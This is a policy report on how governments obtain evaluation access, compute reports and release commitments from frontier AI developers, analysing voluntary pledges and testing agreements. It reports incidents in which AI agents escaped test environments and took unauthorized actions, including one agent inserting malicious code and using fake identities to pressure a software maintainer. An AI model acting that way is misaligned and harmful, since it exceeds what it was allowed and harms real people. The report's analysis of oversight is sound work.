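# Delegating governmental commitments on AI to private developers: evaluation access, compute reporting and release agreements

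## What would it mean for a developer to commit on a government's behalf?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Governments want to test these companies' powerful models before the public can use them, receive reports on the computing power that went into them, and have a say in when and to whom the companies release them. Much of what governments have obtained so far rests on pledges, which are public promises by a company to a government that have no legal force of their own. A government might also promise the same things to another country. It would then depend on the companies to fulfill that promise, because only they can open their models to testing, report their computing power or hold back a release.

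Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of judgment, but California has set a numerical threshold. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the state's frontier AI law in a public database, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

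### What governments ask for

Evaluation access is permission for government or outside testers to examine a model, often before release and with its safeguards reduced. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Testers want them reduced because a model's refusal to plan a cyberattack is poor evidence of whether it could. Developers frequently give models with reduced safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

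*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides testers' access into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. With "black-box" access, testers can only send queries and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, testers can see all the internals and retrain the model. Information may include details of the training data or the developer's own test results. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

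So a bare promise of "access" commits a developer to rather little. Testers who can only send queries may miss a dangerous capability. Deeper access carries its own risks. A tester who can retrain the model and study its filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Access to the model's next-word probabilities can also reveal a company's design secrets. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls, confidentiality agreements and practices borrowed from other industries can probably contain these risks.

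Compute reporting means telling a government about large training runs or about the computing clusters that can perform them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The total depends on which stages of training count. California's law includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. Suppose a developer spends 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the original run and 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. The total under California's law is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. If the law counted only the original run, the model would be below the threshold and the developer could truthfully report nothing. A government can also ask about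 hardware instead of training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) raises the option of requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the full extent of their infrastructure.

A release agreement is an understanding between a developer and a government on when the developer will release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Developers often release models in stages. They may first give a model to selected partners, then sell access online, and perhaps later publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for anyone to download. A developer that can switch off its online service still has no way to recall weights that others have copied.

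Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a current example of both evaluation access and a release agreement. President Trump signed it in June 2026, telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could help the government choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many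 Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Why a government would turn to developers

The most obvious reason to delegate commitments to developers is that they have the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. The list is hand-picked, not exhaustive, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. Companies also have the computing hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, at an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government projects.

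Developers also have the records. They released 80 of those 95 models without training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their largest systems. Outsiders can estimate training compute from hardware, a model's design or, failing that, its test scores, as Stanford HAI explains. These estimates need some public trace of the model, so they are of little use for a training run that nobody outside the company knows about. Policymakers also have limited information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

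States often choose private agents for their expertise or capacity, writes Jessica Green, a political scientist who studied a century of environmental treaties, in The Regulatory Review. Speed is another attraction, since an agreement needs no statute. British ministers set up what is now the AI Security Institute without legislation. CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, but it had completed more than 40 assessments by the time all five major US developers had signed up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

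A government can lose what it gains through a developer's commitments. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress on the June order, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. There is also a conflict of interest, because the company that knows a model best is usually the one that stands to earn money from its release.

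### Four forms of delegation

A developer can act on a government's behalf in at least four ways, which differ in who owes what to whom.

In substitution, a government that could legislate on a public problem accepts a company's pledge instead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a clear example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

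In implementation, a company carries out a duty that the state owes. Green's example is the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol. States agreed to the scheme and delegated the monitoring of offset projects to private firms, supervised by a treaty secretariat. The duty remains the state's, so if the company fails to carry it out, the state has failed to meet it.

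Private rule-making means companies write the standards, or choose who checks them, for a public purpose. A government may ask them to do this, or they may act before a government does. Green describes how two nongovernmental organizations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, now the leading standard for counting corporate emissions, while states were still arguing over emissions trading. The signatories of the White House accord have likewise agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety.

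Representation, in which a company negotiates or makes promises in the state's name, is the most demanding form of acting on a government's behalf. The law of agency has a usable test for it, although that test was written for private dealings, not treaties. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), one person is another's agent only if both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A company that only tells a foreign ministry what its own government would probably accept does not meet that test. Governments have so far kept this role largely for themselves. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that even where companies participate, states set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and control how they are carried out.

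A plain contract differs from all of these because the company promises something to a government only for itself, such as delivering software or letting officials test its model. It does not speak for anyone else, perform anyone else's duty or write rules for others. CAISI's testing agreements look like plain contracts on paper. They begin to become substitution if the government treats them as its reason not to legislate, so judging an agreement requires looking at what the government does with it as well as at its text.

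Someone has to answer when a particular promise fails, and who that is differs across the four forms, even if public and private roles can't be neatly separated. *The Private Role in Public Governance* (Freeman 2000) argues that no realm is purely public or purely private, and that agencies and private bodies make and enforce policy together through negotiated relationships. On this view, contract is itself a tool of government, and private bodies can add to accountability as well as weaken it. That seems right as a description of American administration, and it is a good reason not to treat every private role as an intrusion.

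### An example: two states and three promises

Suppose two rival states, Astria and Belmar, sign a treaty. Each promises the other that a joint team of testers will have 30 days of evaluation access to every new frontier model before its release, and that no model will be released until testing ends. Each also promises to report every training run above 10^26 operations. Private developers own all the frontier models in both countries, so neither government can do any of this itself.

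All three clauses need implementation, because Astria owes the duty to Belmar but only a developer can carry it out. Whether a clause also involves other forms of delegation depends on what Astria does at home.

| Clause | What the developer does for the state | Substitution as well, if | Private rule-making as well, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days of evaluation access | Opens the model to the joint testers | Astria relies on a pledge where it could have passed a law | Developers decide how deep the access goes, or pick the testers |
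| Reports of runs above 10^26 operations | Counts the operations and sends in the figure | Astria relies on developers to come forward | Developers decide which operations count |
| No release until testing ends | Holds back a finished model | Astria has only the developer's word that it will wait | Developers decide what counts as release, or when testing has ended |

Under the access clause, if an Astrian developer gives the testers only a chat window for 30 days, Belmar's complaint is against Astria, which made the promise. Astria may have no complaint against the developer, because the developer pledged "access" and gave some. A statute that specified the depth of access would give Astria grounds for one. The developer would still be implementing Astria's duty, but under a rule that Astria had written.

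The release clause is the hardest to delegate. The other two require a developer to show something, while this one requires it to give up revenue for as long as the testing lasts, possibly while a competitor in Belmar catches up. It also fits badly with the access clause, because the two can end at different times. If the testers find something alarming on day 29, they lose access the next day, but the model must stay unreleased until testing ends. The treaty doesn't specify who decides when that is, and if Astria leaves the decision to the developer, the developer will determine when its own obligation ends.

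Representation would come in when the treaty is made, and none of the clauses needs it. If Astria authorized its largest developer to negotiate the testing terms with Belmar's officials, under Astrian instructions and in Astria's name, the developer would be representing the state. If the developer instead approached Belmar on its own behalf and offered 30 days of access to its model, it would be proposing an ordinary contract with a foreign government. Astria would then have promised nothing, even though Belmar's testers might see the same model.

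### Legitimacy, accountability and enforcement

Legitimacy is one of three separate tests that any such arrangement faces. It concerns the right to decide, and depends on whether the people an arrangement binds or affects could accept the reasons for it and whether someone with public authority approved it. The first condition follows Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The second reflects a concern raised in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that a company's own constitution for its models may improve procedure but still lack a credible link to any political community.

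Accountability concerns answering for conduct. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost requires that others can observe what the responsible party does, that a competent body can demand an explanation, and that this body can impose consequences if the explanation is poor. The last condition is the easiest to leave out. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that a record of who decided what makes people answerable, but they are accountable only if the record can lead to consequences.

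Enforcement concerns the promise itself: whether anyone can make a developer perform it, or make breaking it costly, when the developer would rather not.

An arrangement can do fairly well on one test and badly on another. Rost rates the UK institute "adequate" on accountability, largely because it publishes its evaluations and Parliament can question it, even though it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or block a release. Another analyst might well rate it more harshly, but the distinction also holds in the invented case, where Astria's minister could lose office over a model released too early while the model stayed on sale. Astria could also sign a secret contract with heavy penalties for early release, which a court would enforce in full even though no voter or legislator had seen it.

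## What have developers promised governments, and have they kept their word?

Frontier developers have made three main sets of pledges to governments since 2023: eight commitments to the Biden White House, safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The best study of the Biden commitments found public evidence that the leading developers had done about three-quarters of what they promised, and the other signatories about two-fifths. The true figures could be quite different, because the companies mostly didn't promise to show anyone what they had done.

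### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. All accepted essentially the same short text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The first commitment comes closest to promising evaluation access. Companies promise "red-teaming", in which their own staff and outsiders deliberately try to make a model do harm. The testers must consider biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. But the only outsiders mentioned are "independent domain experts", so a company can keep this promise without giving government testers access to the model.

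Under the second commitment, companies "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and they set up or join a forum for doing so. They also promise to protect the weights of unreleased models, including by limiting access to staff who need it and running a program to detect insider threats. They will offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. For each significant new model, they will publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety tests. The last two commitments are to prioritize research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

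The text doesn't mention training compute or contain anything like a release agreement. The preamble gives companies a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, but none of the eight commitments specifies a test result that would stop a release.

Where the pledge's commitments mention particular models, they also cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model since. If the frontier moves, they don't cover a new model that only matches its rivals, however dangerous it is. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the White House changed this clause for the September signatories, so that a new model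 is compared with the company's own most advanced model. That wording covers companies behind the frontier, but it still leaves out a cheaper model that is slightly weaker than the company's best one, even if its safeguards are worse.

The companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed some mandatory requirements, but nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

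### How much of it did the companies do?

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments' text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and safety frameworks. An automated search with a language model found further documents. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a 1 if public documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described and a 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company could influence its score by choosing what to publish.

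The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but "moderate" might be a better word, since two people who each gave points at random to half the pairs would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, it is unclear what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

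The average score was 53%, and the median was 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
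| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Bounties for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The two figures for weight security come from an inconsistency in the paper. In one place, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, and in another they give it full marks. With the zero, the average for weight security is 17%, the figure in their abstract. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

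The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is inflated. Half the companies don't make audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Without the four indicators for marking content, the overall average would be about 47%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the indicator for information sharing with government, the most relevant one for a government that wants to examine models. Both had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models directly. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium the institute had set up, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they gave the government non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming across all the risk areas in the text.

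The overall average is a poor guide to how frontier developers scored, because many of the signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are mainly known for other software. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

#### What a zero means

A company that scored zero may have kept its commitment without publishing evidence of it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish much about their conduct. A company may have an excellent program for detecting insider threats and not disclose it. For weight security it has a decent reason not to, because a detailed description of its defenses would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company,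 so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

Silence is harder to excuse on public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting safety evaluations. The other 11 did not necessarily break their word, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, and some of those models may not have been powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

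The scores can also be too generous. When a commitment was vague, the team gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. But the team didn't simply accept companies' own accounts. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty program but got none, because it had not specified that the program covered its AI systems.

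The journalist Melissa Heikkilä found much the same pattern when she asked the seven original signatories what they had done, in an article for MIT Technology Review on the first anniversary of the commitments. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The red-teaming result looks better than the 35% in the larger study, but Heikkilä asked only the early signatories, who also did better in that study.

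Neither exercise can show what the pledge changed. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. Their automated search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so it could include practices older than the pledge. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of what the study measured was companies' willingness to sign early.

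### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came with a deadline. The British and South Korean governments obtained them from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the companies had already signed the White House text. The seven newcomers included xAI and companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

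Companies promised to manage risks better, to be accountable for developing and deploying AI safely, and to be transparent enough to outsiders. Their main concrete task was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

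That last promise goes further than anything in the 2023 text or the 2026 accord. Of the three pledges, it is the only one that might require a company to give up a model altogether, which makes it the closest to a release agreement. The word "sufficiently" weakens it, because each company writes its own framework and so has a large say in which risks count as severe and when it has done enough about them. Two companies could find the same danger in their models, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking the promise.

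More organizations have joined since. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions on February 7, 2025, just before the summit in France. The online reference Longterm Wiki gives a total of 20 signatories, including Nvidia.

The Seoul pledge is initially easier for outsiders to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because they only need to see whether a company has published a framework. Checking whether the company followed its framework is much harder, since that requires knowing what its tests found and what its managers then decided. The study by Wang and colleagues doesn't help with either question, because they stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, weeks before the frameworks were due.

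The earlier record on evaluation access is not encouraging. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This does not necessarily show bad faith, since a developer that released no major model in those months may have had nothing to open. Even so, a government relying on advance testing of all four companies' models would have had access to only one company's.

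Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This is a fairly clear example of substituting pledges for legislation. One pledge had produced a disappointing result, and the department responded to a question about legislation by pointing to another.

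### The White House Accord of 2026

The third pledge followed a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. All three companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and the incidents happened during the kind of testing they had promised. The 2023 text doesn't cover keeping a model contained during testing, so a company could have kept all eight promises and still had such an incident.

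Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which appears as xAI in reports of the signing and as SpaceX in later White House statements.

The text is about one page long. Each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The first is "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which directly addresses the recent incidents.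 The other three layers are checks on the first.

The September text had no dates. The administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, began work in October by telling developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on deadlines:

| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
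|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behavior | Announce a plan and timeline by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
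| Independent board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance |

The December deadlines improve on an open-ended promise because they name events that either happen or don't. But they mostly concern setting things up. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, and, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd. Companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without a settled standard to audit against. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, probably before any auditor has reported. The companies also say only that they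 "will aim" to hold that meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

#### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord names no federal agency to supervise compliance, sets no qualifications or test methods for auditors, and doesn't require anyone to publish the audit reports, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the Accord states no consequence for a breach. The board committee must make sure that the problems auditors find are fixed, but it doesn't have to delay a release in the meantime.

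Even if every company fully keeps the Accord, the government gains little of what it has been asking for. No layer of the Accord opens a model to government testers, and none requires companies to report training compute or hold a model back. Those things depend on other arrangements, such as CAISI's testing agreements and the voluntary review under the June executive order. The Accord adds a promise that companies will supervise themselves in a particular way, to standards they set themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected to this, telling the BBC that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

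Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to do the job. He told reporters that the models are "very complex" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" among developers, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The models are complex, but that is a weak argument against using outsiders, because the Accord itself relies on outside auditors to understand them.

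There is some reason to want the inner layers too. On the day of the signing, according to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An internal team with real authority that reports to directors outside management is a plausible remedy for such a failure. National Law Review similarly argues that a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model with known problems, and that the board committee puts those problems before directors whose job is to oversee management.

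Another weakness is that some large developers don't sign. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed in 2023 and at Seoul, and both were among the top six in Wang and colleagues' scores. They can still do everything in the Accord without signing it, but a government that relies on signatures has no ready response when a large developer refuses.

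More than a year before the Accord, Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future pledges. Commitments should specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They should fit the company's role, so that a firm without model weights doesn't promise to guard them. They should also let the public verify compliance, for example through a transparency report six months later. The Accord is somewhat more precise than the 2023 text, mainly because of its December deadlines, although "minimum internal standards" is very vague. It is also better targeted, since its few signatories mostly train frontier models. The exception is Nvidia, which mainly supplies the others with chips. The Accord is arguably worse on public verification, because the 2023 text at least included a promise to publish a report for each significant new model.

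### Did the pledges spread good practice before there was a law?

Defenders of these pledges reply that legislation is slow, and a pledge can get companies doing sensible things in the meantime. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments gave "some measure of accountability" while binding rules were being developed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different approaches and follow one set of practices across countries with different laws.

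Some of the evidence supports the reply. The 2023 text committed companies to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and in the same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. It has since published technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks, the central task of the Seoul pledge. The companies may have been planning the forum anyway, but the timing and the match with the text suggest that the pledge played some part. A pledge also gives critics a standard to judge companies by. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on 30 points only because the companies had agreed to a written text.

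The pattern of the scores is less favorable, because practices spread furthest where companies had their own reasons to adopt them. Every company described its models' capabilities, and most of those that make audio or image models used an industry content-marking standard they had helped to steer. Practices that are expensive or embarrassing for a company, such as publishing safety evaluations or letting a government examine a model, were mostly limited to a few leading companies. This is roughly what one would expect if the pledges helped willing companies coordinate but had little effect on reluctant ones, though the study can't rule out that the reluctant companies would have done even less without the pledges.

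A pledge can also do harm if it makes people think the problem is being dealt with. Wang and colleagues warn that signing one can create an illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. How much this matters depends on what else governs the same models. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to inspection modeled on nuclear treaties, and found that voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. They were also the arrangement actually in use for the most capable systems.

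The reply is strongest for the early years, when nobody knew which practices were worth requiring. It gets weaker as practices settle, because once the leading developers all do something, a law requiring it changes little for them and binds the companies that don't. A legislature could require effective controls and independent tests but leave the technical details open. That would address much of the usual worry that a statute would lock in methods that are still changing. National Law Review suggests that such a rule might stay useful longer than detailed instructions for building a model, and that the Accord may matter more as a draft for legislation than as a safeguard in itself.

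Some supporters of the 2023 pledges made their support conditional on binding regulation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the pledges "a valuable first step" that had to lead to such regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, still counts the pledges among the existing building blocks of a federal safety framework.

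In their pledges, the companies now treat regulation as less certain than they did in 2023. They wrote the 2023 commitments to expire once regulation arrived, assuming that it would. In the Accord, they concede only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes and over which Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had already made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete.

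## How do governments get access to models by agreement?

None of the three pledges gives a government access to a model for testing, so a government testing body signs a separate agreement with each developer. These agreements have led to serious tests and some quick fixes. But they let the developer control most of what the testers see, and they give the government no power to stop a model's release.

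### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST and renamed CAISI in 2025, signed the first American agreements of this kind with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes each one as a framework for the institute to "receive access to major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so the institute could not have sued a company for withholding a model.

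In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not list the changes, but the stated purposes shifted from mostly safety risks in the 2024 announcement to national security in the 2026 one, including understanding "the state of international AI competition". The work seems to have changed less. Tom's Hardware judged that CAISI still did largely the same work as before, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

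The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developers' consent. Much of what outsiders know about its access comes from two accounts that the developers themselves published in September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### From handing over a model to acting on the results

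Testers often work on a version of a model that the public will never use. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that their early version made mistakes in using software tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they thought a better-tuned version might score higher. The version they tested may therefore have been less capable than the public one, and it also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

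A developer can remove a model's safeguards in stages when it gives outside testers access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for developers, ranks these levels of access. The lowest is the ordinary interface with its usual filters. Next is the same interface with the filters off, and then a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. At a higher level, testers can retrain the model without the developer's safety checks.

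The UK institute has received helpful-only models from both companies. Anthropic gave government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. OpenAI went further in some respects, giving the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

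Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a minimum period of access. US AISI and UK AISI describe their period of access to o1 only as "limited". Tests of safeguards can last for months. For example, UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week.

The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part. The UK institute runs its hacking tests in its own research environment, on simulated networks. Until this summer, the institute routinely gave the models open internet access because a human attacker would have it.

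In July 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during testing by the AI Security Institute, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The actions occurred in ten of 122 attempts at a hacking challenge, which the institute ran with seven models. As a "trusted testing partner", the institute could switch off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it did so for the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

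OpenAI and the institute had not fully settled how such tests would run. OpenAI said there were ambiguities in what each side expected of evaluations with internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute acknowledged that it had never specifically told the agents not to exploit the open internet, while OpenAI pointed out that the instructions had identified the networks in scope and named several systems as off-limits. The institute detected the problem on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. An access agreement evidently also needs terms for the testers' conduct, such as who monitors a test while it runs and how quickly each side must report problems. The institute has since said it will monitor tests in real time and stop granting internet access by default.

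When a test ends, the developer usually gets the results before the public does. US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1. Other US agencies give CAISI feedback through a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees much less. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The UK institute publishes more, but according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it had published only two detailed evaluations by February 2026, although it had tested 22 models, which it did not name.

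A bad evaluation result has no automatic consequences. NIST describes the aim of the American agreements as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can fix the problem, fix part of it and release the model, or release the model unchanged. The institutes also don't claim to approve models. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that nobody should read their o1 results as a sign of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

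### The review under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 gave the US government a second route to early access, but only for models with advanced cyber abilities. That route does not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking, although CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

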